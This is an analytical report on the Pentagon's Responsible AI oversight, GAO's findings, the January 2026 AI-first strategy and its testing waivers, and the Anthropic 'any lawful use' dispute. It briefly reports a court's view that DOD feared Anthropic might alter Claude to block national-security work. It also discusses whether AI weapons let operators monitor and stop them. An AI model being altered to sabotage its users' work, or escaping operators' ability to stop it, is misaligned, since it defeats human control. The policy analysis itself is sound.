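Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026) reports that the CDAO's ten authorized Responsible AI posts covered systems engineering and program management as well as ethics. A project team might well want to borrow a systems engineer for a few weeks to help with its requirements, but GAO didn't identify which seven posts were empty, so it's unclear whether the CDAO had one to lend.

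DOD has not finished identifying its experts, so it would also have trouble sending them where projects need them most. It only partially agreed with GAO's 2023 recommendation to set a timeline for identifying them.

A shortage of expertise is harder to verify than the other two obstacles. A reviewer can check whether a tool is on a classified network or whether a contract gives the government access to training data. But an office that asks for an expert may need one, or may have spent little time on guidelines whose core fits on two pages, or both.

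### What "uneven" means

EconoTimes used the word "uneven" in its headline about these results. NPR wrote more bluntly in its headline that the guidelines "aren't always followed". GAO's finding that every component had taken at least one step sounds much more favorable than either headline, but all three descriptions are based on the same survey.

GAO's finding is well supported but narrow. It applies only to the governance tenet, where progress is easiest to show and a first step is enough. It shows that every component had done something about oversight, but it doesn't mean that all ten projects were following the guidelines.

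NPR's headline would also be true if just one project fell short. The four answers on requirements probably include such a project, unless each was either an experiment without formal requirements or a case where the official misunderstood the question. The four offices that had not identified risks further support the headline. The three that didn't know about monitoring add very little support, since a team that hasn't deployed anything hasn't yet failed to monitor it. The headline's main weakness is the word "followed", which could lead readers to assume that the tenets were binding rules for each project.

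GAO's finding and NPR's headline are compatible. The finding is more informative about whether components had begun to set up oversight, while the headline is closer to what the answers suggest about the projects.

"Uneven" is less clear. If it means that some projects did well and others did badly, the totals aren't enough to show it, because the weak answers might be spread almost equally among the ten. If it means that the components had got further with some tenets than with others, the evidence is better, because nine had at least begun to set up oversight bodies, while only six had identified risks. But this comparison makes progress on governance look somewhat better than it was, because it counts work that a component had only started.

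DOD has no measure of its own that would settle the question. According to Bureaucracy Times, GAO found that the CDAO had tracked which of the Pathway's actions were complete but had not developed metrics for implementing Responsible AI itself. Line 1.1.3 of the Pathway calls for such metrics, so it is probably among the 29 unfinished actions, perhaps along with line 1.1.4, which depends on it.

According to Bureaucracy Times, DOD's strategic management plan for fiscal year 2025 aimed to complete 56 percent of the Pathway by the end of fiscal year 2024, 76 percent by the end of 2025 and 84 percent by the end of 2026. According to the April 2026 records, about 55 percent was complete with roughly five months left in fiscal year 2026. That was about 21 percentage points below the 2025 target and slightly below the 2024 target.

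Asking the same ten teams again would be more informative about the projects than any completion rate, especially if each team also gave the date it expected its system to enter service. If a team three months from fielding still didn't know who would monitor the outputs, that would be strong evidence that it had neglected the guidelines, but the same answer from an experiment with no fielding date would mean little.

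## The January 2026 strategy and the case for speed

Hegseth signed DOD's current AI strategy on 9 January 2026, about five months after GAO's survey closed. The six-page memo (Department of War, 2026) orders the whole department to become an "AI-first" fighting force. Two companion memos came out the same day. According to *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, a guide for contractors by the law firm Holland & Knight, one of them orders a rebuild of the Advana data platform. The other makes Emil Michael, the under secretary for research, the department's only chief technology officer and abolishes three groups that had coordinated innovation. Hegseth presented the program in a speech at SpaceX's headquarters in Texas on 12 January.

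Like the 2021 memo on the tenets, the strategy isn't a formal issuance, but it probably has more practical force. Hegseth gave named offices deadlines of 30 to 180 days, required monthly reports to his deputy and tied future funding to results. The Pathway's deadlines and reporting requirements were much looser.

### Projects, deadlines and waivers

The strategy centers on seven "pace-setting projects". Swarm Forge pairs elite units with technology companies to find new ways of using AI in combat, Agent Network develops AI agents that help manage battles, and Ender's Foundry works on simulations. Open Arsenal is supposed to turn technical intelligence into weapons within hours, and Project Grant applies AI to deterrence. The last two projects serve the whole department. GenAI.mil provides commercial AI models, and Enterprise Agents develops a playbook for agents that do office work.

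Each project has a single accountable leader, who must show progress every month to the deputy secretary and Michael. A first demonstration with users was due within six months, by 9 July. The military departments, combatant commands and defense agencies each had to name at least three more projects that would follow the same approach. The CDAO ranks these additional projects by speed and impact.

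Monthly reporting is demanding oversight compared with a Working Council that went at least seven months without meeting. A stalled project would be hard to hide, but an unsafe one would be easier to hide because a leader can report excellent progress on a system that nobody has tested properly.

Hegseth also wants the latest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, and he made this a primary criterion for buying models. Suppose the hypothetical Army team used a commercial model to summarize its drone software's findings, and needed six weeks to test each new version. To meet the target, it would have to shorten the test or field the model before finishing it. A vendor that spent three months adapting each release for military use would also be at a disadvantage.

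The memo's passage on "blockers" matters most for oversight. It lists data sharing, testing and certification, contracting, hiring, and authorizations to operate, which are the security approvals that software needs before it can run on a DOD network. Michael sets up a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. In the speech, Hegseth said the department now treats such barriers as "operational risks", according to Lopez's official account, *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

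Some of these barriers should probably be removed. If the Navy has already approved software for its secret network, the Army may gain little by repeating the whole review. The memo calls for components to accept each other's approvals quickly, but it doesn't distinguish between a duplicate test and the only test a system will get.

Nearly everything in the Responsible AI system, including the tenets and the Pathway, is DOD policy rather than statute. The testing rules in Directive 3000.09 are also policy, so the board might be able to waive some of them, although the directive has its own, narrower waiver clause. The board cannot waive the law of war or tests that Congress requires. The Senate has proposed writing some of the directive's testing rules into law, which would prevent the board from waiving them. The memo doesn't require the board to publish its waivers, so outsiders may never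 learn which requirements it has waived.

### What the strategy measures

The strategy requires the CDAO to create measures of how quickly projects deploy AI, how long their operational cycles take, how much people use the systems and how much the systems affect missions. Use and mission impact are to be the main basis for deciding which efforts get more money and which end. The CDAO also has to set benchmarks for the "objectivity" of models.

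None of these is a measure of safety. The memo doesn't call for error rates, accident counts, records of how often operators override a system, or estimates of harm to civilians. Its classified annex and the others it refers to might contain such measures, but the memo describes them as covering special initiatives that the department will also accelerate. The CDAO must also set criteria for "robust experimentation" and could include safety in them.

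Mission impact comes closest to measuring safety, since a targeting tool that usually fails won't help a mission, but it is much less sensitive to rare, serious errors. If the Army's software found 95 of every 100 military vehicles and labeled one civilian bus as a troop carrier, its effect on the mission could look excellent. Measures of use are worse indicators of safety, because people may use a tool on their commander's orders, and a flaw does more damage in a popular tool than in an unused one.

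The memo also orders components to use special hiring authorities to fill AI roles faster. The Responsible AI Division doesn't seem to have benefited, since officials did not expect to fill its empty posts.

### A new meaning for Responsible AI

Hegseth devoted one paragraph of the memo to "clarifying" Responsible AI. He barred models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers, and told the department to use models free of company policies that might limit lawful military uses. The CDAO had until 9 April to make objectivity a primary criterion for buying AI. The under secretary for acquisition had until 8 July to put "any lawful use" language into every DOD contract for AI services. The CDAO must also align all existing AI policy with the memo.

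In his speech three days later, Hegseth defined responsible AI more fully as "objectively truthful AI capabilities, employed securely and within the laws" that govern the department. He added that the days of "equitable AI" were gone.

The 2020 principles cover much more ground than this definition. The table compares them with the closest passages in the memo and the speech.

| Principle | Closest passage in the memo or speech | Comparison |
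|---|---|---|
| Responsible | Every pace-setting project has one accountable leader | Both make people answerable, but the leader answers for pace and results, not for appropriate care |
| Equitable | No ideological tuning; an end to "equitable AI" | The wording conflicts, though both oppose some kinds of bias |
| Traceable | Program managers must get open interfaces and documentation for outside integrators | This helps others connect to a system, but doesn't reveal its training data or methods |
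| Reliable | Truthful answers; frequent experiments in the field | Both value accuracy, but the memo lists testing as a possible blocker |
| Governable | None | The memo has nothing on detecting unintended behavior or switching a system off |

The conflict over "equitable" is partly about what the word means. The 2020 principle concerns unintended bias, while Hegseth used the word for diversity programs and social justice. An officer who read only the speech might drop a test of whether software makes more errors in some regions because the test was labeled as equity, even though those errors would make the software a worse weapon.

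An objectivity benchmark wouldn't replace that check. The memo addresses answers to users' prompts, so a benchmark might test whether a chatbot's answer to a factual question changes with the question's political framing. Target recognition software doesn't answer questions, and its most dangerous errors are unrelated to ideology.

The companion memos may somewhat improve traceability. Holland & Knight expects the rebuilt data platform to increase demands on contractors for logs, records of where data came from, and evidence of how AI contributed to a decision. The aim is mainly to help DOD pass a financial audit, but a program office could also use such records to trace an error.

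Hegseth did not repeal the five principles, and the memo doesn't mention them. In October 2026 GAO still described Responsible AI as the approach that implements them. They also remain in Directive 3000.09, which the CDAO cannot rewrite alone. Change is more likely to come through the order to align existing policy, because it lets officials remove passages one document at a time, with much less attention than a formal repeal would get.

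The department has already given its acquisition leaders guidance on the ban on ideological tuning. Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that the department's contracting policy chief had sent them a memo on President Trump's directives about "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality".

### "Any lawful use"

AI companies usually have usage policies that list what customers agree not to do with their models. "Any lawful use" terms remove those limits for DOD, leaving it bound by the law and its own rules. There is a good democratic argument for this, since voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but neither has much say over a company's terms of service. Commanders also need to know before an operation that a supplier won't object partway through.

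The best-known dispute over these terms is with Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), DOD asked the company in fall 2025 to accept all lawful uses as a condition of putting Claude on GenAI.mil. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that surveillance law had not anticipated AI. These limits were purely contractual, since the company could not enforce them technically or directly see how DOD used the model. Hegseth maintained that no vendor should hold a veto over the department. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, similarly argues in *AFPI Responds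 to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a supplier with control over lawful military uses creates operational uncertainty. On 27 February 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply chain risk. The California court ruled on 27 August that the designation was unlawful retaliation for the company's criticism. But on 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted 2–1 to uphold a separate designation under another law. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, quotes the majority's view that DOD "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to keep it from doing national security work. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October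 to rehear the case. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant it.

Other companies have been more willing to accept DOD's terms. Toh and Mullins (2026) write in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* that DOD's deals with these companies appear to give it more control over how it uses their models in military operations. Holland & Knight expects the new terms to conflict with companies' usual safety limits and suggests that some companies may need separate products for DOD and other customers.

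The main difficulty for oversight is that a lawful use can still be a bad idea. No law forbids the Army from asking a general-purpose chatbot to sort vehicles in drone video, even if the chatbot is poor at it. A vendor's usage policy might have ruled this out. Without one, DOD's own testers have to find the problem, so "any lawful use" makes the department's internal testing more important while the strategy treats testing as a possible obstacle.

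### The argument for speed

Hegseth's memo asserts that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". It doesn't define alignment. AI researchers generally use the word for how well a system's behavior matches what its developers and users intend. No current model is perfectly aligned, so if the claim only means that DOD shouldn't wait for perfection, almost everyone would agree. It becomes controversial when officials use it to justify less testing. That stronger argument has four premises:

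1. The United States is in a race with its rivals over military AI.
2. Commercial models improve so quickly that a delay of months leaves troops with inferior tools.
3. DOD's own tests, approvals and committees cause much of the delay.
4. The delay does more harm than the faults that extra testing would find.

The race is the least disputed of these. GAO also warns that adversaries are investing heavily in AI. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, an essay by National Defense University researchers Annett and Giordano (2026), describes rival states' work on "intelligentized warfare" and the pressure it puts on US forces to adopt AI faster. It adds that the same pressure can make institutions less tolerant of deep evaluation and debate. So although the race is a reason to hurry, we should also expect it to make people hurry too much.

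Cameron Stanley, who leads the CDAO, has gone further, answering calls for a slowdown in AI development by describing "unilateral disarmament" as the wrong approach (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). But slowing AI development is a much bigger step than spending another month testing one system, and a military can oppose a slowdown while still testing what it buys.

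Whether delay leaves troops with inferior tools depends on the tool. A general-purpose model from a year ago may well be far behind the newest one. How well the Army's vehicle software works would depend much more on whether its training footage resembles where the drone flies than on the model's age, so waiting for better winter footage could improve it more than switching to a newer model. A new model can also fail in ways the old one did not.

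There is decent evidence that reviews cause delay. In his January speech, Hegseth promised that Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company xAI, would go live on GenAI.mil later that month. Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that it arrived on 31 August, together with ChatGPT. ChatGPT had gone through months of security testing, according to Tucker (2026) in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*. Adding a new vendor is probably harder than updating a model already in place, so these launches are not a strict test of the 30-day target. But they suggest that the strategy had not eliminated security reviews nearly eight months after Hegseth signed it.

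A shortage of computing capacity causes delays as well as reviews, and a board that waives paperwork can't fix it. At a conference in September 2026, Stanley said this shortage was what scared him about putting AI into everything.

The final premise is the hardest to defend as a general rule, because whether it holds depends on the system. Suppose the Army's software needs a three-month test with a 20 percent chance of finding a serious flaw. The test is worth the wait if fielding the flawed software would do more harm than 15 months of using good software would do good (three months divided by 0.2). A tool for drafting memos would rarely cause that much harm, since someone can correct a bad draft, but software that leads an artillery unit to fire on a bus could easily do so. During a war, though, working software might save lives every month, which would weaken the case for waiting.

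The memo applies the same approach to GenAI.mil, which helps people write reports, and Agent Network, which covers everything from campaign planning to "kill chain execution". Both have monthly reports, speed metrics and a board ready to remove barriers. A better strategy would allow quick releases where mistakes are minor and reversible, and require more evidence elsewhere.

### The argument for trust

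The Pathway and GAO don't defend slowness. They argue that responsible development is the faster route, for three reasons:

1. People hesitate to use AI that they don't trust.
2. Testing, training and monitoring give them good grounds for trust.
3. The adoption gained this way is worth more than the time it takes.

Surveys outside the military support the claim about hesitation. Rogelberg (2026), in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use*, cites one from the software company WalkMe in which only 9 percent of workers trusted AI with complex tasks, and more than half had bypassed AI tools to do work by hand. WalkMe helps companies get employees to use software, so it has some interest in the problem. Rogelberg also describes a study in which the Brookings Institution, a think tank, attributed slow adoption in federal agencies to shortages of skilled staff, a risk-averse culture, difficulties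 with buying and funding, and low public trust in AI. These findings support both sides, since Hegseth could point to the risk-averse culture and GAO to the lack of trust and skilled staff.

The claim that testing produces trust is less certain. A test that finds serious faults should reduce trust, at least until somebody fixes them, which is part of the test's value. Operators may also never hear about the results, or may trust a tool because their colleagues like it. The Pathway's goal is justified confidence, which is a higher standard than getting operators to use the tool.

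The claim that testing saves more time by building trust than it takes up is plausible for weapons. Operators who see a targeting tool fail in its first week may ignore it for a year, even after an update fixes the fault. The claim is less plausible for low-stakes tools, because a few users can try them and warn the others. DOD doesn't appear to have published a comparison of how quickly units adopted well-tested and poorly tested systems, which would be the most direct evidence.

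### GenAI.mil and the cuts to the test office

GenAI.mil, which DOD launched in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, is the best evidence for the strategy's side. According to Rogelberg, Michael said that 80,000 people in the department were using commercial AI tools that month and 1.5 million were by June 2026. Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*, reports a later figure from James Mazol, Michael's deputy, of 1.7 million out of 3 million personnel. About 500,000 of them seemed to use generative AI nearly every day.

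These numbers are a problem for a strong version of the trust argument. Well over a million people started using the platform while most of the Responsible AI Division's posts were empty and much of the Pathway was unfinished. DOD staff were evidently willing to try a chatbot before that work was complete.

But GenAI.mil did involve testing, including the long security review of ChatGPT. Much of its work is also easy to check. Michael's example was a report to Congress that would otherwise take 200 hours of staff time and now takes five. A person can read the draft before it goes out, whereas a soldier under fire may have only seconds to judge a label on a screen. Rogelberg also notes that the quality of the work remains unproven. A large number of users shows that people find a tool convenient, but they may not have good reasons to rely on it.

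The user counts are uncertain. Mazol said 1.7 million people had ever used the platform, but Graham reported more than 2 million users in a single week, and the two articles came out one day apart. Perhaps only one figure includes contractors. Mazol also dated the figure of 80,000 generative AI users to January 2025, when the administration took office, eleven months earlier than Michael did. If the department is going to fund projects based on how many people use them, it needs more consistent definitions.

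Mistakes will have more serious consequences as the platform spreads. Mazol said that DOD would put the newest commercial models on its secret and top-secret networks and into its most restricted programs. Work on those networks is much closer to combat than ordinary office tasks are, and the Marine Corps lacked Responsible AI tools there.

There don't seem to be public figures showing whether programs moved faster after the deep cuts to the Pentagon's operational test office began in May 2025, as they should have if testing were the main obstacle. The cuts could even have slowed some programs, because a program that still legally needs a test has to wait longer when there are fewer people to plan it and review the results.

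The office's job was to find failures, so a lack of reported failures since the cuts would not show that the cuts were harmless. The success of GenAI.mil does not show this either, because the office tests weapons and its cuts probably had little to do with how many people use a chatbot.

### Before and after January 2026

The problems that GAO found began before the strategy. The council's lapse, GAO's survey and the CDAO's move all came before it, as did the start of the cuts to the test office. GenAI.mil also opened a month before Hegseth signed the memo, so the strategy didn't cause its launch, though it may well have helped the platform grow.

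The count of filled posts was taken one month after the memo, and the count of unfinished actions three months after it. The strategy could in principle have affected both, but most of the Pathway's delay had built up before the memo, and CDAO officials blamed the empty posts on the 2025 restructuring.

The strategy may have put in writing a preference for speed that already guided the department's leaders. Feinberg's order moving the CDAO had already demanded speed, and Hegseth had begun cutting the test office three months before that order. The same preference could help explain why the Responsible AI Division stayed short of staff in 2026, but not why the council stopped meeting in 2024.

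Measuring the strategy's own effects will require newer evidence. The most useful would be a list of the Barrier Removal Board's waivers and a record of which tests each pace-setting project finished before its first demonstration in 2026.

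## GAO's recommendations and the Pentagon's response

GAO addressed two recommendations to the Secretary of Defense, who had signed the January 2026 strategy. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, GAO recommended that the CDAO issue a charter for the Working Council and address the workforce needs of the Responsible AI Division. DOD agreed with both recommendations but had carried out neither by 22 October 2026.

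### What each recommendation requires

The charter recommendation addresses GAO's finding that the council went months without meeting. GAO says the CDAO should "define roles, responsibilities, and meeting frequency" for the forum where officials discuss and resolve Responsible AI issues. A signed charter covering those points would probably satisfy the recommendation, which makes progress easy to judge. But GAO could close the recommendation when it receives a copy, before the council has met under the new rules. The council's meeting record over the following year will show whether the charter works.

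Because only three of ten posts were filled, GAO recommends that the CDAO "take action to address Responsible AI workforce needs" and so help meet DOD's "desired objectives" for Responsible AI. As summarized, the recommendation doesn't require the CDAO to fill the seven empty posts. Hiring seven people would be the simplest way to comply, but the CDAO might instead borrow staff from its other branches, assign some duties to the components, or study how many people the work needs. This flexibility is reasonable because nobody has shown that ten is the right number, but it means GAO will have to use much more judgment in deciding when DOD has done enough.

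Tying the staffing to DOD's objectives creates a possible loophole. The CDAO has orders to align existing AI policy with the January 2026 strategy. If that leads DOD to scale back its Responsible AI objectives, three people might be enough to meet them. GAO would then have to decide whether that counts as meeting the staffing need.

### What DOD has said

GAO said DOD agreed with both recommendations by email. EconoTimes reported on 24 October that GAO listed both as open and had set no completion date. NPR asked the Pentagon when it planned to make the changes and got no response. As of early December, DOD did not appear to have announced a charter or new hires.

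Federal hiring usually takes longer than two months, so less than two months of inaction is weak evidence of anything. The lack of a date is more worrying. It's also unclear how DOD's agreement on staffing fits with CDAO officials' statement to GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during the restructuring. DOD may have changed its mind, it may plan to meet the need without hiring, or it may have agreed because agreeing required nothing of it. A published plan would make clear which explanation is right.

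Hegseth's views on committees could be another obstacle. In his January speech at SpaceX, he complained that the department "operates on staffing and committee cycles measured in months and years". ("Staffing" here probably means circulating a document among offices for comment, as it often does at the Pentagon.) He might want to abolish a council that meets every quarter. But the Working Council mostly shares information and passes problems upward, and projects don't seem to need its approval. If the charter stated that no project has to wait for the council, the recommendation would fit the strategy fairly well.

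### How GAO follows up

GAO can't compel DOD to follow its recommendations, so it publicly tracks whether DOD does. It gives each recommendation a status on its website, such as "Open", "Open – Partially Addressed" or "Closed – Implemented", and updates the entry once it has confirmed what the agency did, so an agency's promise to act isn't enough to close a recommendation.

The DoD Inspector General labels recommendations differently from GAO. It calls a recommendation "resolved" when managers have agreed to carry it out or proposed a suitable fix, and "closed" only after verifying the work. Under those definitions, GAO's two new recommendations would already count as resolved, even though DOD has not carried them out.

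Federal law also requires an agency's head to tell Congress in writing what the agency has done or plans to do about GAO's recommendations, generally within 180 days of the report. For this report, the deadline would be about 12 April 2027. The statement should be more useful than the email, particularly if it gives dates.

When an agency still doesn't act, GAO can send Congress a "matter for congressional consideration", which is also a suggestion that Congress can ignore. In the October 2026 report, GAO suggested that Congress consider directing DOD to carry out earlier recommendations on AI collaboration and the AI workforce. Bot Mutiny reports that GAO listed these recommendations as open in May 2026.

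The suggestion to Congress doesn't cover the two new recommendations, which makes sense because DOD has only just agreed to them and should have a chance to act. But the older recommendations deal with much the same problems on a larger scale. The new ones cover one council's charter and the staffing of one small division, while the older ones cover DOD's whole AI workforce and who does what in all of its AI work.

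### The 2022 recommendations on strategy and collaboration

In March 2022, GAO published a review of DOD's AI strategies, its inventory of AI activities and how its organizations worked together. GAO found that nine AI strategies and plans did not fully describe the resources and risks involved, and that the inventory left out classified activities. It made seven recommendations, and DOD agreed with all of them.

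GAO has closed six of the seven recommendations as implemented. Three of these led fairly directly to changes at DOD. The department's November 2023 AI strategy included more of what GAO thinks a strategy needs, and the guidance that followed in 2024 set up an annual review and a process for measuring performance.

GAO used "implemented" flexibly when it closed the other three recommendations. In one, it had asked for a roadmap for the AI inventory. Officials promised it by the end of 2022, but the roadmap GAO accepted came only after an October 2023 White House order, when the president's budget office asked DOD for a plan to track its AI spending. GAO decided that this met the intent of its recommendation.

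In another recommendation, GAO asked for a plan to develop the Joint Common Foundation, a shared platform for building AI, and bring users onto it. DOD merged key parts of the platform into Advana and gave GAO a roadmap in January 2023. DOD later stopped supporting the Joint Common Foundation, which the CDAO confirmed in a September 2025 memo. GAO still closed the recommendation as implemented because DOD had produced a roadmap and adopted alternatives.

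In its sixth recommendation, GAO called for common AI terms across the department. The CDAO issued a lexicon in September 2023, which was enough for GAO to close the recommendation. However, when GAO followed up on its later workforce review, it found that DOD's plans still used inconsistent terms, such as "innovation workforce" and "digital talent", for groups that include AI staff.

The seventh recommendation, which remains open, asked DOD to finish and issue guidance on the roles and responsibilities of the services and other organizations that collaborate on AI. In September 2024, officials expected to publish the CDAO's charter by October and then a "Capstone Directive" defining those roles. The charter came out a month late. The directive had not appeared by August 2025, when Feinberg moved the CDAO and ordered an update of the charter. DOD may therefore have to revise the charter before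 it can finish the directive.

### The 2023 recommendations on the AI workforce

GAO reported in December 2023 that DOD couldn't fully identify who was in its AI workforce or which jobs required AI skills. DOD had described AI work roles and listed some occupations that involve AI work, such as computer scientist. But it had not assigned anyone to finish the remaining steps, which included coding the roles in personnel databases, creating a qualification program and updating workforce guidance.

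The coding matters because an occupation is too broad. Two Army computer scientists may look the same in a personnel system even if one tests target recognition software and the other maintains a payroll database. Without the coding, the hypothetical Army team would have to ask around to find a tester for its vehicle-finding software, and the department couldn't tell how many such testers it had or would need in five years.

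DOD partially agreed with GAO's three recommendations and proposed changes to them. In August 2024, it sent GAO a corrective action plan with dates. The table shows these recommendations alongside the one from 2022 that is still open.

| GAO's request | DOD's answer | What DOD promised or reported | Latest published status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022: Define roles and responsibilities for AI collaboration | Agreed | The CDAO's charter by October 2024, followed by a Capstone Directive | Open; charter issued in November 2024, no directive as of August 2025 |
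| 2023: Assign responsibility for defining and identifying the AI workforce | Partially agreed, then agreed in the 2024 plan | New guidance and a workforce manager in each component, by the end of March 2027 | Open |
| 2023: Set a timeline for that work | Partially agreed | Code the AI work roles by September 2026, with more money needed to do everything GAO asked | Open |
| 2023: Make the department's personnel plan consistent with its strategic plans | Partially agreed | A personnel plan for fiscal years 2024 and 2025 that DOD considered better aligned | Partially addressed |

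DOD had made some progress on the personnel plan. The new version included trials of ways to recruit AI specialists, with targets such as shorter hiring times. GAO kept the recommendation partly open because of the inconsistent terms.

GAO last updated these three entries in September 2025. The deadline for coding the work roles has since passed, and there is no public sign that DOD met it.

### How well agreement predicts action

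At first glance, DOD's agreement seems to be a good predictor of whether it will carry out a recommendation. It fully agreed with seven recommendations in 2022 and carried out six. It partially agreed with three in 2023 and has completed none. It fully agreed with both new recommendations, so they seem to have a good chance of being carried out.

But there are only ten recommendations, and the 2022 group has had 21 more months. The difficulty of the work explains the results at least as well as DOD's initial answer does. GAO closed the six mostly because DOD had produced a document, such as a strategy, a roadmap or a lexicon, that a central office could largely write itself. The one still open from 2022 also calls for a document, but the services have to accept what it says about their responsibilities. Two of the workforce recommendations involve many personnel offices, new guidance and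 probably more money.

The new recommendations resemble earlier ones that DOD hasn't finished implementing. The charter would define roles and responsibilities for collaboration, as the missing directive would, and the staffing recommendation, like an earlier one, concerns the workforce.

The charter is still the easier of the two, because it covers a single council and the CDAO can approve it. DOD took between about 10 and 24 months to produce the main documents that satisfied GAO after the 2022 review. At that pace, the charter would appear between August 2027 and October 2028. It could come much sooner, since it might be only a few pages long, but it could also be delayed by the revision of the CDAO's own charter.

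The staffing recommendation is much less likely to be carried out. DOD's agreement doesn't provide a budget or lift a hiring restriction, and the officials responsible had already predicted that they wouldn't hire. DOD will most likely start by producing a plan. After the 2023 report, it took about eight months to send GAO a plan for the wider AI workforce, and two years later all three workforce recommendations were still open.

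Readers following the new recommendations can treat GAO's "open" label as good evidence that DOD hasn't finished, but "closed" is weaker evidence that the underlying problem is gone. The lexicon is the clearest example. For the council, knowing when it last met and which problems it solved would be more informative than the label.

### What Congress has done

Congress had given the CDAO more oversight work before GAO published its report. The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, enacted on 18 December 2025, creates a "cross-functional team" led by the CDAO to assess AI models. The act requires DOD to assess its major AI systems by 2028 and then brief Congress, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025), an entry in an online collection of AI laws. The team will end by 2030.

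This team could do some of the work that the Responsible AI Division doesn't have enough people to do. It might also compete with the division for the same specialists, since someone at the CDAO will have to organize the assessments. The law has an advantage over the Working Council's arrangements, because DOD would be disobeying Congress if it let the team lapse.

The same act requires a senior committee to prepare DOD for much more advanced AI. LawAI, which analyzes AI law and policy, reports that the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff will co-chair the committee, and that it must report to Congress by 31 January 2027. A committee that senior could settle disputes that the Working Council's colonels can't, but its subject is future AI, so it would not replace a forum where the Air Force can ask the Navy how to set up a review board.

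Neither provision carries out GAO's suggestion to Congress, and lawmakers don't appear to have acted on it. The obvious place to do so is the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2027. MeriTalk, a government technology news outlet, reported that the House passed its version on 22 July 2026 by 219 votes to 206, while the Senate was stalled on its own. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House bill with the Senate committee's draft, which suggests that the full Senate had not yet passed a version. Both texts predate GAO's report, but the older recommendations had been public for years.

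*Senate Bill 4784* (2026), from the Senate Armed Services Committee, includes sections on carrying out auditors' recommendations. Section 321 covers GAO's recommendations on military exercises and wargames in the Indo-Pacific, and Section 352 covers the inspector general's recommendations on the welfare of military working dogs. The AI part of the committee's summary of the bill lists no similar section for GAO's AI recommendations. A short section could name the four open recommendations, set a deadline for each and require a report to the defense committees.

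Congress could also apply more pressure. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, notes that the Senate bill restricts travel for some officials until they meet set objectives. Two of its sections limit travel funds for the under secretary for research, who now oversees the CDAO. If a similar clause withheld some of his travel money until the council had a charter, the Pentagon would probably write one quickly. This would work less well for staffing, because the CDAO could meet a headcount requirement by transferring people who knew little about Responsible AI.

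The Senate bill would do more to regulate AI systems themselves. According to the Senate Armed Services Committee, it would put DOD's review process for autonomous weapons and AI capabilities into law, with standards for human judgment and testing. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that these systems would have to let operators supervise and stop them, give their controllers adequate monitoring data, and keep records of how they selected targets. The bill would also ban the use of AI in any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Most of the language comes from a bill by Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it into the draft. The committee also encourages DOD to "maximize uses" of AI, so the rules are meant to accompany rapid adoption.

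Several of these provisions would address weaknesses in GAO's survey more directly than GAO's own recommendations do. If the law required monitoring data, a team building a covered weapon would find it hard to answer "don't know" about monitoring. A central repository would collect failures, unintended behavior and near misses, which would be better evidence about safety than the number of completed Pathway actions. The bill also calls for security standards for AI agents and a study of how to make commercial online software available on classified networks. The study might eventually help with the Marine Corps' complaint about missing tools.

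Like much of DOD's existing policy, the bill gives work to offices that may be too small to do it. The Pentagon's operational test office would have to ensure that the systems work in realistic conditions against adaptive enemies. But the Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

In the House, Representative Pat Harrigan's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* proposed rewriting part of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2019 so that the CDAO would lead a set of activities to coordinate AI work. This would strengthen the office's legal position after its move down the hierarchy, but it would not by itself set out what each service should do, which GAO asked for in 2022.

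Outside groups are also pressing for changes to the final act. *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, published by the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, eight days after GAO's report, urges Congress to include robust safeguards. GAO's old recommendations would need only a few extra lines. House and Senate leaders could add an order to carry them out when they negotiate the final text, though the Senate committee's draft doesn't seem to include one.
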